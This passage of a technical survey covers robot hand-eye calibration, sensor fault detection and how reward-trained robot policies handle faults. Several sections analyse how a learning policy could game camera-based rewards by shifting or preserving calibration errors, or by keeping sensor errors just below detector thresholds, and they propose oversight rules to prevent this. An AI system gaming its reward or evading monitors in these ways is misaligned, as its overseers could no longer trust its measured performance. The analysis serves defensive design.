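4. **Move the arm and check again.** The program keeps each candidate fixed and scores it against images of the arm in other positions. It ranks candidates by their median scores and keeps the best.
5. **Choose the next pose.** A learned policy picks where the arm should go next.

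The fourth step resolves most of the ambiguity. From one partial view, a forearm in one place can look like an upper arm in another. In three examples, the best candidate after a single image was 33 to 44 cm off. As the arm moved, wrong candidates predicted links where the images showed none, and after eight images the chosen candidate was within 3.1 cm. Readjusting every candidate on each new image would defeat the test, because a wrong candidate could then be adjusted to fit each one. Giving the program the same image eight times helped little or not at all, so the benefit comes from the movement.

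The policy in the last step learned by reinforcement learning in simulation. Its reward at each step is

r = −10 e_trans − 10 e_rot + 0.2(√n − 1) + w Δκ

Here e_trans and e_rot are the errors in the camera's estimated position and orientation. Of 80 fixed points on the robot's surface, n is the number the camera can see, and Δκ, weighted by w, is the fraction it sees for the first time. The first two terms reward accuracy, the third discourages poses that take the arm out of view, and the last favours poses that show new parts of it. Because of the square root, going from 0 to 16 visible points adds 0.8 to the reward, while going from 64 to 80 adds only 0.19.

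Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy on a physical Franka arm with the camera in 25 different places. Each method moved the arm eight times. The error is the average distance by which the estimated calibration misplaces points on the robot:

| Method | Error under 2 cm | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| HECK with the learned policy | 76% (19 of 25) | 1.49 cm |
| HECK with a scripted circular path | 60% (15 of 25) | 1.79 cm |
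| Checkerboard | 40% (10 of 25) | 2.34 cm |

The first two rows differ only in the poses the arm visited, so comparing them shows how much choosing the poses helped. Their results differ by four camera placements, which is encouraging but not much data. The checkerboard gave no result at six placements, mostly because it looked too small from far away. The reference calibration also came from a printed board, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of a few millimetres.

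More images did not always help. On the scripted path, the median error fell to 1.51 cm after four moves, then rose to 1.79 cm, likely because an image with little new information can still reshuffle the candidates.

HECK is the clearest case of training a robot to maintain its own calibration, because the reward is the accuracy of the calibration itself. The simulator computes the reward from the true camera pose, so a wrong estimate doesn't score higher in training for looking convincing. But the reward covers only recovering a calibration, so it doesn't train the arm to avoid knocking the camera.

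### Detecting a change and correcting one

A checkerboard routine corrects a calibration but doesn't detect that it has changed. Someone has to suspect a problem and set up the board.

*ARC-Calib* (Chanrungmaneekul, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the calibration board with exploratory motions. The robot turns one joint at a time, so points on the arm move in circles, which look like ellipses in the image. A program uses the shape of the ellipses to estimate the joint's axis as seen by the camera, then matches it with the axis computed from the joint angles. In simulation, the average error was 7.9 cm and 1.3° after three motions, and 0.65 cm and 0.24° after 25. On a physical Franka arm, the method stopped after 26.5 motions on average. An outline of the robot drawn with the resulting calibration overlapped the real one by 94%, compared with 84% for a marker-based method.

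This procedure stops when its estimate is stable, and it discards observations that differ too much from the current estimate, which protects it from tracking errors. But if someone bumps the camera halfway through, the correct new observations will differ from the old estimate, and the procedure could discard them.

HECK handles a moved camera better because it proposes new candidates with every image and gradually gives old images less weight when scoring them. In 25 recordings of a physical arm, the camera's position changed by 6 to 55 cm partway through. In 23 of them, the error fell back below 3 cm within four images. However, each image takes about 11 seconds to process, so any reward computed from the camera could be wrong for most of a minute.

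HECK also gives no warning when it fails. The scores looked normal in two recordings where it failed. In one, a person walking past caused the program to locate the robot incorrectly, and the estimate ended up 56 cm off. In the other, only the gripper was in view.

*Continual Hand-Eye Calibration for Open-world Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of change, where a robot moves from room to room. The paper's network estimates the camera's pose from each image by recognising the surroundings, so it needs no stored camera pose. To learn a new room, it needs images with known camera poses. It also trains on saved images from earlier rooms, chosen to cover many viewpoints, so that it doesn't forget those rooms. On two public sets of indoor images, it located the camera accurately 74.9% and 91.8% of the time after learning every scene, about 9 points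 better than a strong existing method.

Other tools do detect changes. *Lollypop* (2026) checks a camera headset against a separate reference target. The typical error was 0.80 pixels with a good calibration and 5.63 pixels with one of the errors the experimenters introduced on purpose. It also grew as people put the headset on, took it off and bumped its markers. *EgoSteer* compares the observed shape of a robot with its 3D model and recalibrates if they don't line up. Hwang, Seo and Won's simulated system runs a check before each new job. The check takes 64 to 86 simulator steps, while a full calibration takes 2,200 to 6,500. In 76 checks, the system kept the old calibration 74 times and recalibrated twice.

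| Method | Detects a change? | Corrects it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | No | Yes, when someone runs it |
| Single-joint motions (Chanrungmaneekul and colleagues) | No | Yes, when someone runs it |
| HECK (Zhang and colleagues) | No | Yes, with each new image |
| Room recognition (Li and colleagues) | No | Yes, by estimating the pose afresh |
| Reference target (*Lollypop*) | Yes | No |
| Shape comparison (*EgoSteer*) | Yes | Yes, in a separate step |
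| Check before each job (Hwang, Seo and Won) | Yes | Yes, by recalibrating |

If a system corrects a calibration error without reporting it, rewards computed earlier with the wrong calibration stay in the training data.

### Movements that leave the answer open

Some movements can't reveal a calibration error however many images the camera takes. The shift part of AX = XB shows why:

(R_A − I) t_X = R_X t_B − t_A

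R and t are the rotation and shift parts of each symbol, and I means no rotation. If the gripper only turns about a vertical axis, the rotation doesn't change the vertical part of t_X, so the left side is the same whatever that part is. The camera could be 5 cm higher than the stored value and the data would fit equally well.

Small turns are nearly as bad. For a turn of angle φ, an error in the right-hand side produces an error in t_X that is 1/(2 sin(φ/2)) times as large. A 1 mm error stays 1 mm at 60° but grows to 19 mm at 3°.

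Hwang, Lee and colleagues saw this on a physical xArm6 whose wrist turned only 1.5° to 3.8° between poses. An existing method that compared neighbouring poses was off by 10.2 cm. The same solver's error fell to 3.9 cm when they used the same images but chose pairs of poses with more varied rotation axes. Their complete method reduced the error to 1.35 cm.

Mobile robots have the same problem. *Observability Investigation for Rotational Calibration of (Global-pose aided) VIO* (2025) proves that driving in a straight line leaves at least one part of the rotation between a camera and a motion sensor undetermined, and confirms this in real experiments. *Online Self-Calibration for Visual-Inertial Navigation Systems* (2022) finds that the motion sensor's internal calibration is especially vulnerable to this problem. A delivery robot that mostly drives down corridors would therefore collect plenty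 of data but still leave part of its calibration undetermined.

One remedy is to avoid updating calibration values that the data can't determine. When a simulated sensor rig turned about only one axis, the method in *Observability-Aware Intrinsic and Extrinsic Calibration of LiDAR-IMU Systems* (2022) identified the direction that the data couldn't determine and kept it near its starting value. This gave more accurate results than updating everything, but it doesn't correct a wrong starting value.

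Errors in the arm can also be mistaken for camera errors. If a joint's zero is off by 1°, a gripper 0.6 m from that joint is about 1 cm from its calculated position, and a program that assumes the joint angles are correct may attribute the difference to the camera. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tried letting their program adjust the arm's poses as well. This cut the error from 8.1 to 2.5 cm in one physical test but made the results worse in the other and in simulation. Their final method therefore starts by assuming the arm's poses are correct and allows adjustments only if the images fit poorly.

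### When a policy gains from a calibration error

In the cases so far, the robot's movements have been uninformative by accident. A policy whose reward depends on the calibration could also learn movements that shift the calibration in whichever direction raises its reward. None of these studies tests this, so the argument below is based on how the methods work.

A robot working for reward is a poor source of calibration data, because training has shaped its movements around the existing measurements. Eye trackers can have a similar problem. *EyeO* (2023) recalibrates an eye tracker for people who type by looking at letters. If the tracker is off, they may look slightly to one side of a letter to select it, so their gaze while typing partly reflects the error. When they read what they have typed, they have no reason to compensate, because their gaze isn't controlling anything. EyeO uses the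 difference between typing and reading to correct the calibration.

Suppose a robot has to push a block 30 cm and gets a reward if the camera measures the distance as within 1 cm of that. If the robot stops at 28.5 cm, it gets no reward. But suppose a program also recalibrates the camera during the attempt by comparing the gripper's position in the image with the position calculated from the joint angles. If the robot first presses its gripper against a wall so that the arm bends back by 6 mm, the program treats the 6 mm mismatch as camera error and shifts all the camera's readings forward. The block at 28.5 cm now reads as 29.1 cm, and the robot gets the reward. The same problem occurs when a force sensor is zeroed while the gripper is pressing on something.

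A policy could also preserve an error by avoiding the movements that would reveal it. Suppose the stored camera height is wrong in a way that raises the reward. If the policy turns the wrist only about the vertical axis, the height can't be determined from those movements, so a cautious program leaves the wrong value in place. Training would favour such a policy, because attempts that included revealing movements would trigger a correction and score lower afterwards.

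Rewarding a robot for a good calibration score would create a similar problem. When only the gripper was visible, HECK's scores looked normal even though its estimate was badly wrong. A policy trained on hardware to maximise those scores could learn to show the camera as little of the arm as possible. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by training on the true error, which only a simulator can provide.

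Fast recalibration reduces some of these incentives. If a robot knocks a camera and HECK corrects the error within a minute, the error has less time to increase the robot's reward. But the knock also does little to lower the reward, so training discourages it less.

### Who may change the stored calibration

Existing systems limit automatic changes, mainly to guard against bad data. Ali and colleagues let a program correct only the rotations between the cameras, once per recording. The program accepts a correction only if it improves the fit on held-out data and the result is within about 1° of the factory value. *Ego-1K* allows changes to rotation and focal length but not to the cameras' positions. In the calibration tool in *cuRoboV2* (2026), a person places a box around the robot in the camera's view, the program aligns a model of the robot to the points inside, and the person saves the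 result.

Measuring the 1° limit from the factory value limits the total correction. If each correction could instead move up to 1° from the previous one, ten corrections in the same direction could add up to 10° without breaking the rule.

Acceptance tests catch many bad estimates, but not all. In one simulated scene, repeated patterns caused Hwang, Lee and colleagues' program to estimate camera poses incorrectly. A test for competing answers rejected 55 of these estimates, which would have been off by 1.62 m on average. The fallback estimates were off by 17 cm. But in other scenes, 62 of 440 accepted estimates were more than 1 cm worse than the fallback.

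These rules were not designed with a reward-seeking policy in mind. For a robot that learns from camera-based rewards, the argument above supports stricter ones:

- The policy can request a recalibration but can't write the stored values, and can't choose the data that determine them. A separate program runs the calibration movements, which could come from a policy like HECK's, trained only for accuracy.
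- The calibration stays fixed during an attempt, so that no action can change how the program scores the rest of it.
- A program can make small corrections within a fixed distance of a trusted reference value, after checking them against a target or camera that the reward doesn't use.
- Larger changes need a person's approval.
- The system records every change, and the training program recomputes or discards rewards that depended on the old values.

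The last rule matters most for algorithms that store past attempts and keep learning from them, because one bad calibration can otherwise affect training long after someone has fixed it.

The main objection is that a 1° limit would block HECK from correcting a camera that has moved by 24 cm, which is when automatic recalibration is most useful, and that people who approve many changes may stop checking them carefully. A compromise is to let the robot act on the new calibration but ignore camera-based rewards in training until a person or an independent target confirms the calibration. The robot could then keep working, and a wrong calibration would cause some failed attempts, but the robot would not learn from it. No published experiment compares rules for changing a calibration while a policy is learning from it, so it is unclear how well this would work in practice.

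## Detecting a faulty, blocked or drifting sensor

A program knows the state of the world only through sensor readings, so it can check a sensor only by predicting its reading from other information, such as a second sensor or the laws of motion. The difference between the actual and predicted readings is called the residual, and most fault detection consists of deciding whether a residual is too large to be noise.

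*Review on Fault Diagnosis and Fault-Tolerant Control Scheme for Robotic Manipulators* (Quamar and Nasir, 2024) divides fault diagnosis into three tasks. Detection establishes that something is wrong and when it started, isolation finds the faulty part, and identification determines the type and size of the fault. For a robot that learns from reward, detection is enough if the training program discards the suspect attempt. Keeping the attempt and correcting its reward also requires isolation and identification, to establish which reading was wrong and by how much.

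### Predicting a reading

The simplest way to predict a sensor's reading is to use a second sensor of the same kind. If two speed sensors read 0.50 and 0.90 m/s, at least one is wrong, but the readings don't show which. A third reading of 0.52 m/s suggests that 0.90 is wrong, and a program that always uses the middle reading will use 0.52. Early fault-tolerant robots carried spare sensors and motors for this reason, and Quamar and Nasir say the spares made the robots more expensive and complex. Duplicates can also miss an error that affects all of them at once, as Verma and Bernstein (2023) point out in *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*. For example, three cameras behind the same dirty window would produce matching images.

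A physical model can predict one sensor's reading from sensors of other kinds. Kukreja (2023), in *Model-Based Sensor Diagnostics for Robotic Manipulators*, simulated a robot joint in which a motor drives the load through a gearbox and a spring. The twist of the spring gives the torque, so

residual = K × (θ_L − θ_M/G) − τ

Here K is the stiffness, θ_L and θ_M are the angles of the load and the motor, G is the gear ratio and τ is the torque sensor's reading. Kukreja's program smoothed the residual and raised an alarm when its size exceeded 12 Nm. The residual crossed that threshold when Kukreja added an offset to the torque reading, and also when the reading got stuck.

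Kukreja deliberately gave the program an imperfect model, with a stiffness of 80 Nm per degree, while the simulated joint's stiffness was about 100. If the spring twists by 0.5°, the true torque is about 50 Nm but the model predicts 40, so even a healthy sensor has a residual of 40 − 50 = −10. A sensor that reads 20 Nm too low would have a residual of 40 − 30 = +10 and raise no alarm, while one that reads only 5 Nm too high would have a residual of 40 − 55 = −15 and raise one. A threshold wide enough to allow for errors in the model also misses sensor faults that offset those errors.

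If engineers have no good model of the machine, they can still use relations that hold for any moving body, such as the link between position, rotation and acceleration. Verma and Bernstein use these to find which sensor on a vehicle is faulty. Their program makes three comparisons, each in the forward and sideways directions, and each leaves out at least one type of sensor. For a ground vehicle, the pattern of mismatches points to the fault:

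| Faulty sensor | Compass, radar and gyro | Radar, gyro and accelerometers | Compass, radar and accelerometers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Match | Match | Match |
| Compass (magnetometer) | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |
| Radar | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Gyro (turning rate) | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Forward accelerometer | Match | Forward mismatch | Forward mismatch |
| Sideways accelerometer | Match | Sideways mismatch | Sideways mismatch |

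Verma and Bernstein tried this on data from a physical rover driving a zigzag on a tennis court. They added heavy noise to the radar readings in one test and a slow oscillation to the gyro readings in another. On data from a physical quadcopter, they added an offset to an accelerometer. All three tests produced the right pattern, but one example of each fault gives little evidence of how often the method would fail.

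A fault detector can also learn the relation between sensors from data. Mitrevski and Plöger (2023), in *Data-Driven Robot Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Generative Models*, used a physical transport robot with four powered wheel units, whose motor currents rise and fall together in normal driving. For each pair of wheels, a program computed the correlation between the currents over the last 100 readings. A small neural network learned to generate samples of these correlations as they appear in normal driving, and the program raised an alarm when the measured correlations differed too much from those samples.

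The experimenters then cut the communication to two of the wheels, one after the other, and reconnected them. The program was correct in 88.6% of its alarms (the precision) and caught 75.6% of the faulty time steps (the recall). It missed many of the others because a correlation computed over 100 readings takes a while to change. With a different type of learned model, precision was 92.1% but recall was only 34.6%, so the choice of model matters a lot.

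To find the disconnected wheels, the program searched for a small set of wheels that would explain every alarm. With wheels 3 and 4 disconnected, every pair raised an alarm except wheels 1 and 2. If at most two wheels are faulty, they must be 3 and 4. If three could be faulty, then wheels 1, 2 and 3 would also explain the alarms, as would 1, 2 and 4, so getting the right answer depends on assuming that faults are rare.

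### Deciding when a residual is too large

A residual often has several parts, such as errors in three directions, and some parts are noisier than others. The standard test combines them into one number:

D = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

r is the list of residuals, rᵀ is the same list written as a row, and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each residual normally varies and how they vary together. If the errors are independent, D is each residual divided by its standard deviation, squared, and then summed over all the residuals. With standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, residuals of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 m/s give D = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9. If the first residual rises to 0.3 m/s, D is 14.

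With normally distributed errors in three dimensions, a healthy sensor's test statistic exceeds 11.34 in 1% of tests, so an engineer who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate sets the threshold there. A value of 9 passes, and a value of 14 raises an alarm. But a robot might run the test 100 times a second, which would produce one false alarm a second on average.

A persistence rule requires several bad tests in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors in successive tests are independent, three in a row happen by chance about once in a million tests, or once every 2.8 hours at 100 tests a second. In practice, a gust of wind or a rough patch of floor disturbs many tests in a row, so false alarms would be more common.

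Persistence rules are poor at finding small, steady errors. Suppose a fault shifts a residual by one standard deviation. A test with its limit at three standard deviations catches it about 2% of the time, and three catches in a row are very rare. A cumulative sum works better because it adds up the evidence:

g = max(0, previous g + z − 0.5)

Here z is the residual divided by its standard deviation, and the program raises an alarm when the sum g passes a limit, say 15. When the sensor is healthy, z averages zero, so subtracting 0.5 at each test pulls the sum back down. When the fault is present, the sum grows by about 0.5 per test and reaches 15 after about 30 tests, or 0.3 seconds. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, false alarms come about once every 58 hours. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects errors in the other direction.

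The right balance between catching failures early and avoiding needless stops depends on how much harm a late alarm does. An alarm that comes in time to correct the grip on a fragile vial is worth much more than one that comes after the vial has broken. In their survey of robot learning, Gao and colleagues recommend measuring how many failures a detector misses, how often it stops the robot needlessly per hour of planned work, and how quickly the robot protects itself once a deviation is detectable. They also point out that the same reading can be normal at one moment and a fault at another. For example, a robot tightening a cap should feel resistance only after the threads engage.

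### How a filter can hide slow drift

All these tests assume that the fault does not affect the prediction. A Kalman filter breaks this assumption because it predicts each reading from an estimate that the same sensor has already influenced.

Suppose a robot is standing still and its speed reading drifts upwards by 0.01 m/s every second. The filter takes 100 readings a second, so the drift is 0.0001 m/s per reading. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate by K times the residual, with K = 0.1. The estimate follows the drifting reading slightly behind, and the gap stops growing once each correction equals the drift per reading:

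0.1 × residual = 0.0001, so residual = 0.001 m/s

After a minute, the estimate is about 0.6 m/s too high while the residual is still 0.001 m/s. If noise gives the residual a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, neither the standard test nor the cumulative sum above will detect the drift. Averaging the residual would eventually reveal it, but the average would need about 22,500 readings, or almost four minutes, to stand three standard deviations above zero. By then the estimate would be more than 2 m/s too high.

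A larger gain makes the problem worse because the estimate follows the drift more closely. A filter that updates a force sensor's zero similarly hides a steady press.

The remedy is to check the suspect sensor against a prediction it can't influence. A program can run a second filter that leaves the sensor out and compare the two filters' estimates. This works only if the remaining sensors are good enough. On the HoneyBadger, a speed estimate from accelerations alone went wrong within seconds. A program can also check its estimate when the true value is known. If all four feet are on the ground and the joints haven't moved for a second, the speed should be zero, and any other estimate is an error unless someone is dragging the robot.

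### Checking that a camera can see

The simplest health checks only show that a sensor is connected and sending data. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes two such checks for the laser scanners on a physical hospital transport robot. One checks that the robot's computer recognises the scanner, and the other, called a heartbeat, checks that the scanner's driver is still sending messages. Both would pass even if a coat covered the scanner. The same checks work for cameras but have the same weakness, so engineers also check the images themselves.

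- **Old or missing images.** The camera gives each image a number that goes up by one. A repeated number means the program has received an old image again, and a gap means that images have gone missing. The camera has to add the number itself, because a faulty driver could put new numbers on old images.
- **Frozen images.** Electronic noise makes two raw images differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves, so a run of identical images suggests that the camera has frozen. Very dark or heavily compressed images can also be identical, so this check needs some care.
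- **Blockage.** A covered lens usually produces an image that is very dark or has few sharp edges. A blank wall also has few edges, so a program might raise an alarm only if the detail disappears suddenly or if the robot's position means it should be seeing something else.
- **Dirt.** A smudge on the lens stays at the same pixels while the scene moves behind it. As the robot moves, a program can look for patches of the image that hardly change.

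These checks would stop the cleaning robot from earning its reward with a covered lens, as long as the scoring program treats a failed check as a missing reading.

Checks on the camera and its image quality would not have caught the simulated hand that hovered in front of the ball, because the camera was working and the images were new, sharp and well lit. To detect this kind of occlusion, a program has to work out what the camera should be able to see. It can compute which pixels the robot covers, as Hu and colleagues did for their planner. If the robot covers the place where the object was last visible, the program can mark the object's position as unknown. It would also do this during many genuine grasps, so a system with only one camera would often have no score when the score matters most.

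### Moving the robot to test its sensors

Some faults don't show up during ordinary work, even with good statistical analysis. In active fault detection, as Verma and Bernstein describe it, the system makes a controlled movement and compares the measured response with a model's prediction.

To check a wrist force sensor, the robot can lift its gripper clear of everything and turn it over. If the gripper weighs 3 N, the reading along the sensor's axis should change by 6 N. A change of only 5.4 N would mean the sensor has lost a tenth of its sensitivity, which taring can't reveal. To check a camera, the robot can turn its head by a known angle. If the focal length is 600 pixels and the camera turns 10°, a distant point at the centre of the image should move by 600 × tan 10° = 106 pixels. If the image is frozen, the point won't move.

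The robot can also look at a known target. A printed marker of known size and position tests the calibration, and a lamp that flashes in a random pattern tests whether the images are live and whether anything is blocking the lamp. HECK's consistency check uses the robot's own arm as the target.

Active tests take time, and each one checks the sensor only at that moment. If the test always comes at the start of an attempt, a policy could pass it and tamper with the sensor afterwards. As with calibration, a separate program should choose when to test and control the movement. Testing again at the end of an attempt, before the reward enters the training data, would catch lasting damage such as a bent camera mount, but not an arm that blocked the view for a few seconds during the attempt.

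### What safety standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. To assess the reliability of safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, engineers usually use a general machinery standard, ISO 13849-1. One of its measures is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect, weighted by how often each failure occurs. Coverage below 60% counts as none, and 99% or more counts as high. In some of the designs the standard defines, a single fault must not disable the safety function, which usually means using two channels that check each other.

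These rules apply to the parts that keep people safe. If a robot uses one set of sensors to stop and a separate camera only to compute its reward, the rules don't cover the camera, so the robot could meet the standard while the camera was blocked. Diagnostic coverage also depends on estimates of how often each failure occurs, and training can change how often a robot's movements cause failures.

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One requirement of the rules, which form UN Regulation 185, concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* contains a proposed explanation that the phrase covers any failure in the system's ability to drive in the conditions it was designed for. This includes warnings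 from other systems in the vehicle, faults that a human driver would notice without a warning, and faults inside the automated system itself.

On that reading, a muddy lens counts as a fault if it stops the car from driving properly, even though no hardware has broken. This definition is sensible for road safety, but it would exclude a sensor error that raises a training score while leaving the car able to drive.

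### When training selects the faults

Ordinary fault detection assumes that faults are accidental, like a worn cable, so the size of the error doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. But a policy can learn to cause sensor errors that stay just below the threshold, because attempts that set off the alarm score badly in training and attempts that don't set it off score well.

Take the HoneyBadger's reward again, with a target of 0.5 m/s and a true speed of 0.3 m/s. Suppose an alarm ends the attempt if the speed estimate is more than 0.15 m/s away from an independent measurement. Ignoring noise, the reward per step depends on how much the gait inflates the estimate:

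| Error in the speed estimate | Alarm? | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.80 |
| 0.05 m/s | No | 0.85 |
| 0.14 m/s | No | 0.94 |
| 0.20 m/s | Yes | 0 from then on |

If accidental errors were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 m/s, the detector would catch 70% of them. After training, the errors would collect just below the 0.15 m/s threshold, and the detector would catch almost none. A detection rate measured on accidental faults is therefore a poor guide to the rate for faults that training has selected. The detector is still useful because it limits how much a policy can gain. Without it, an error of 0.20 m/s would earn the full reward of 1.0. A team can work out this limit in advance by calculating how much the reward could rise if every reading were wrong by just under its threshold.

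Detection often improves abruptly once a fault reaches a certain size. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that detection accuracy rose sharply when the standard deviation of sensor noise reached about 0.010 to 0.011, and was close to 100% above that. For errors in speed, the change came at about 0.036 to 0.040. Anything that keeps an error slightly below the size at which detection improves would usually avoid being detected.

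Rules that reduce false alarms also miss some errors. If an alarm requires three bad tests in a row, it will miss an error of any size that lasts for two tests and then disappears for one. A cumulative sum would catch large bursts like these, but with the settings above, it would take more than three hours on average to catch a constant error of 0.1 standard deviations. Using several tests together catches more errors, but still not all of them.

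Learned detectors have a further problem while the robot is being trained. Mitrevski and Plöger's network learned from normal driving, and they note that different operating conditions may need different models. A robot that is still learning keeps changing how it moves, so a fixed model of normal behaviour would soon raise false alarms. Engineers could retrain the detector on recent attempts, but if those attempts contain an exploit, the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

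### Errors in several sensors at once

Voting among duplicate sensors relies on their faults being independent. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong in 1% of attempts. If the faults are independent, two or more sensors are wrong together in about 0.03% of attempts. If the faults all come from hard landings that disturb all three sensors, they are wrong together in 1% of attempts, over 30 times as often. If hard landings also raise the reward, training will make them more common.

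Walking robots may already be vulnerable to this. Each foot on the ground gives a seemingly independent estimate of the body's speed, but if all the planted feet slide backwards at the same speed, the estimates match perfectly and are all wrong.

Two simultaneous faults can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In Verma and Bernstein's table, a compass fault causes mismatches in two comparisons, and so does a gyro fault. Together they cause mismatches in all three, which is the pattern for a faulty radar, so an engineer relying on the table would replace the working radar. Verma and Bernstein designed the method for one fault at a time and say that it can't determine which sensors are faulty if several fail together.

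Control theorists have worked out how many corrupted sensors a program can identify under ideal conditions. They call the problem secure state estimation, and they developed it to protect machines from hackers who send false readings. The result makes no assumption about the source of the errors, so it also applies to errors that a policy causes. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, use this model:

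x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here x is the state of the machine, u is the commands and y is the readings from p sensors. The matrices A, B and C describe how the machine moves and what its sensors measure. The list a(t) holds the errors, which are zero for intact sensors and can be anything at all for corrupted ones. The theorem needs several conditions:

- the machine is linear, and the program knows A, B, C and the commands exactly
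- the intact sensors have no noise
- at most s sensors are corrupted, and the set of sensors at risk stays the same.

Under these conditions, a program can always recover the true state and the errors if and only if the state is still observable after removing any 2s sensors. Observable means that the remaining readings, taken over time, fit only one state.

The number is 2s because the program has to rule out a rival explanation. Suppose corruption in either of two different groups of s sensors could explain the readings. Both explanations have to fit the readings of every sensor outside the two groups. If those sensors determine the state, both explanations must give the same state. If they don't, two different states can fit all the readings, and no calculation can show which is correct.

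At least one sensor must remain after removing 2s of them, so s must be less than half of p. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (2012) established this limit earlier, and also showed that almost all linear systems with three sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves that, for linear systems, identifying the corrupted sensors requires the same condition as recovering the state.

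Three speed sensors on a robot moving at 0.30 m/s illustrate the limit:

| Readings (m/s) | Middle reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.30 | Correct speed, and the odd reading is the faulty one |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | Wrong speed, and the working sensor looks faulty |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.60 | Wrong speed, but the disagreement shows that something is wrong |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | Wrong speed with no sign of a fault |

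Three sensors aren't always enough to identify even one fault. Suppose a robot has two position sensors and one speed sensor, and the position sensors always differ by 1 m. The speed readings are consistent with both, because a constant offset doesn't affect how fast a position reading changes. The theorem's condition fails here because the speed sensor alone can't determine where the robot is once both position sensors are removed.

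Real robots have noisy sensors, and their motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands or a gripper makes contact. They therefore don't meet the theorem's conditions and will usually do worse than the limit. The best way around the limit is a sensor that the policy can't affect. If an engineer knows that the robot can't affect one of the three speed sensors, such as an overhead camera with a clear view, the engineer can trust its reading over the other two even when they agree. For a robot that learns from reward, one such sensor is more useful than several extra ones mounted on its body.

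### A detector tested on a learned walking policy

Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested detectors on a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran every test in simulation, mainly on a Unitree Go2 quadruped, and injected 37 faults, including offsets, stuck readings, drift and false foot contacts. Some were severe; an offset of 0.3 rad/s in the gyro's turning-rate reading stopped the robot from walking properly in all 16 attempts.

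The method uses the effect of sensor readings on the robot's actions to find faults. A simple model learns to imitate the policy by adding a correction from each sensor to a regular gait. When a joint's total correction is more than two standard deviations from its usual value at that point in the stride, the program checks which sensors pushed it in the abnormal direction and flags the one with the largest total as possibly faulty.

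| Method | Faulty sensors identified, out of 37 |
|---|---|
| Departure from each sensor's normal reading | 8 |
| Boosted trees, a more flexible imitation of the policy | 5 |
| Ziegler and colleagues' model | 27 |
| Gradients from inside the policy | 33 |

The boosted trees predicted the policy's actions almost exactly as well as the simple model did, so imitating a policy accurately isn't enough to find the faulty sensor. Ziegler and colleagues' method identified 27 of the 37 faults, but that probably overstates its accuracy somewhat, because they chose 10 of the faults after seeing how it did in early tests. It identified 8 of those 10 and 19 of the rest. On two other simulated quadrupeds, it identified 6 of 13 faults and 8 of 13.

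Those figures are for a program that already knows there is a fault. In a separate test of detection, Ziegler and colleagues' method raised an alarm in 454 of 640 faulty episodes and in none of 64 healthy ones. A conventional detector, which counted readings more than two standard deviations from normal, never raised an alarm. Its threshold was the highest count in any second of the fault-free calibration episodes, so a single rough second may have set it too high. Ziegler and colleagues tried no other thresholds, so the result is better evidence that choosing a threshold is difficult than that conventional detectors generally fail.

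The successful detector has gaps that a learner could exploit. It can't raise an alarm until about 5.5 seconds into an episode. It also raises one only if roughly three-quarters of the one-second windows so far look abnormal, so an error that comes and goes could go undetected. These choices make sense for a fault that starts at the beginning and lasts, as all the injected faults did.

The policy was also no longer learning, so it could not find errors that the detectors would miss. The results therefore apply to accidental faults in a reward-trained robot, not to faults that training favors because they raise reward. Testing for those would require a policy that keeps learning from the monitored sensors, and a separate record of the true state to show how much of any rise in reward came from undetected errors.

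## What a robot should do after a sensor fails

After a detector raises an alarm, the robot must act within a fraction of a second. If the robot is learning, a program must also score the attempt with some sensor readings missing, and a bad scoring rule can reward the robot for causing faults.

### Black images and frozen images

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, tested two trained vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, with one faulty camera. The policies used a scene camera, a wrist camera and, in most tests, proprioception. The experimenters either turned one camera's images black or kept repeating the image from the moment the fault began. They ran 450 attempts per condition on simulated tabletop tasks, and ten per condition on a physical WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. These are the success rates with proprioception when the fault lasted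 from the start:

| Camera input | π0.5, simulated | GR00T, simulated | π0.5, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 98.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% | 9 of 10 |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8% | 9.3% | 5 of 10 |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0 of 10 |

The wrist camera mattered more because it shows the object up close. When Suh and colleagues erased only the objects from its simulated images, the success rate fell below 3%, even though the scene camera still showed the objects.

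Success rates hide much of the difference between the two faults. These are the physical outcomes for π0.5 on one set of 150 simulated attempts, with the wrist camera faulty from the start:

| Outcome | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Force above 100 N for five steps in a row | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
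| Exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

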